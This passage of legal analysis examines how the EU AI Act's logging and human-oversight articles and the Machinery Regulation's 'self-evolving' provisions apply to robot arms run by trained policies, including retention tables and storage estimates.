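Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations where the system may present a risk, detect substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use, but they don't have to explain each output.

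Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. As far as appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

- understand the system's capabilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
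- decide not to use it, or override its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar means that brings it to a halt in a safe state

A person overseeing a robot arm can exercise these abilities over tasks and some subtasks, but hardly over individual commands. Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every output, so a supervised robot could comply if its overseer has enough time and information to act.

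The delegated acts must also reflect Article 19, which requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs they control for at least six months. The table compares this period with those in machinery law.

| Record | Machines concerned | Retention period |
|---|---|---|
| Software interventions and safety software versions | All | Five years after the upload |
| Decisions of software-based safety systems | Self-evolving machinery | One year after collection |
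| Automatic logs of high-risk AI | Machinery with high-risk AI, once a delegated act applies | At least six months under the AI Act; the delegated act will set the rule for machinery |
| Technical documentation | All | At least ten years after the machine goes on the market or into service |

The acts don't have to reflect Article 26, which requires companies that use high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Manufacturers will therefore have to make their robots possible to oversee, but how well the overseers are trained may depend more on workplace law.

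### Does a trained policy that no longer learns "evolve"?

The Machinery Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers VLA policies, most of which keep fixed parameters after training. The one-year record, the task limits and the duty to communicate planned actions apply to these robots only if the term covers their policies.

Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, supports a broad reading that includes trained models even if they are frozen before sale. It argues that the risk comes from behaviour that emerged in training, which can be unpredictable whether or not learning continues. There is a good case for this, because a frozen policy can leave its task space or confuse an operator just as easily as one that is still learning. A narrow reading would also exempt a policy that the manufacturer retrains every month, although it may change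 far more than a machine that adjusts one setting by itself. However, Intertek cites no authority for its interpretation, and it sells AI assurance services.

The wording better supports a narrow reading of "self-evolving", under which the behaviour has to change after the sale. The term ordinarily describes something that changes itself. The rules on risk assessment refer to hazards during the machine's lifecycle that are foreseeable "as an intended evolution" of its behaviour, and a frozen policy has no such evolution. Annex I also lists safety components "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". If every trained model were self-evolving, "using machine learning approaches" would have been enough.

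There are also intermediate cases, such as the 96-robot study by Chao Yu and colleagues, in which researchers retrained a shared policy on experience the robots had collected. The policy doesn't change itself if engineers test and release each new version, but a fleet that retrains and updates its policy automatically seems self-evolving even under the narrow reading.

No binding answer exists yet. At the European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025), officials said that binding interpretation is a matter for the Court of Justice. The Commission is preparing a guide, but it will not be binding, according to the draft minutes of the European Commission's *10th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2026). According to IBF Solutions, the expert group endorsed four chapters on 5 November 2026, but the texts on AI-based safety functions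 and autonomous mobile machines were still unfinished.

### Does the recording duty reach a policy that only performs tasks?

Suppose the policy in the running example only moves dishes, while separate software without machine learning limits the arm's speed and stops it when a scanner detects a person. Even if the policy makes the machine self-evolving, it isn't clear whether the one-year record has to cover the policy's decisions, the safety software's decisions, or both.

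The text refers to "software based safety systems ensuring safety function". A safety function serves a protective measure that eliminates or reduces a risk, and putting a plate in the sink isn't a protective measure. The record's purpose also suggests that the requirement doesn't cover software for such tasks, because an authority can use the safety software's data to check whether a stop worked without knowing why the arm moved.

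However, the duty appears in a paragraph about self-evolving control systems. If it covers only the conventional safety software, it leaves out the part of the machine that prompted the special rules. For example, when the arm knocked over the cup, its speed was within the limit and nobody was near. The safety software did not need to intervene, so its record would contain almost nothing about the accident. An authority might also need the policy's commands to judge whether the safety software responded correctly.

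The narrower interpretation seems stronger here too, as long as the separation is real. If the manufacturer's risk assessment relies on the policy to steer around people or grip gently, the policy helps provide protection. So does a learned failure detector that stops the arm to prevent injuries. If such a system counts as self-evolving, it falls under Annex I, Part A, and the manufacturer must involve a notified body, which is an independent assessment organisation. A detector that only prevents wasted attempts wouldn't trigger this requirement.

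For an arm with a frozen policy and separate safety software, the possible outcomes are:

| Interpretation | Task limits and communication of plans | One-year record |
|---|---|---|
| The policy isn't self-evolving | No special duty | None |
| The policy is self-evolving, but the record covers only safety software | Required, communication where relevant | Scanner readings, speeds and stop decisions |
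| The policy is self-evolving, and the record covers it too | Required, communication where relevant | The same, plus the policy's images, chunks and commands relevant to safety |

The five-year log and the rules on emergency stops apply whether or not the AI Act classifies the policy as high-risk. The Future of Life Institute's text excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, but includes AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. It doesn't specify whether to judge that danger assuming the separate safety software works. High-risk status also depends on whether the product needs a third-party assessment, and Annex I of the Machinery Regulation doesn't list ordinary robot arms. The policy in the running example may therefore never have to meet the logging and oversight requirements in the delegated acts.

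Preparing for the broader interpretations needn't take much storage. If the safety software writes 100 bytes 50 times a second, one eight-hour shift a day produces 36 GB in a year of 250 working days. Keeping the policy's full 35 GB per shift as well would take almost 9 TB. If the arm has 20 safety stops a day, saving only the minute around each one would reduce the policy's data to about 360 GB. Those records would be enough to examine the stops, but they would not include the minute in which the cup fell unless someone noticed the accident and saved the recording.
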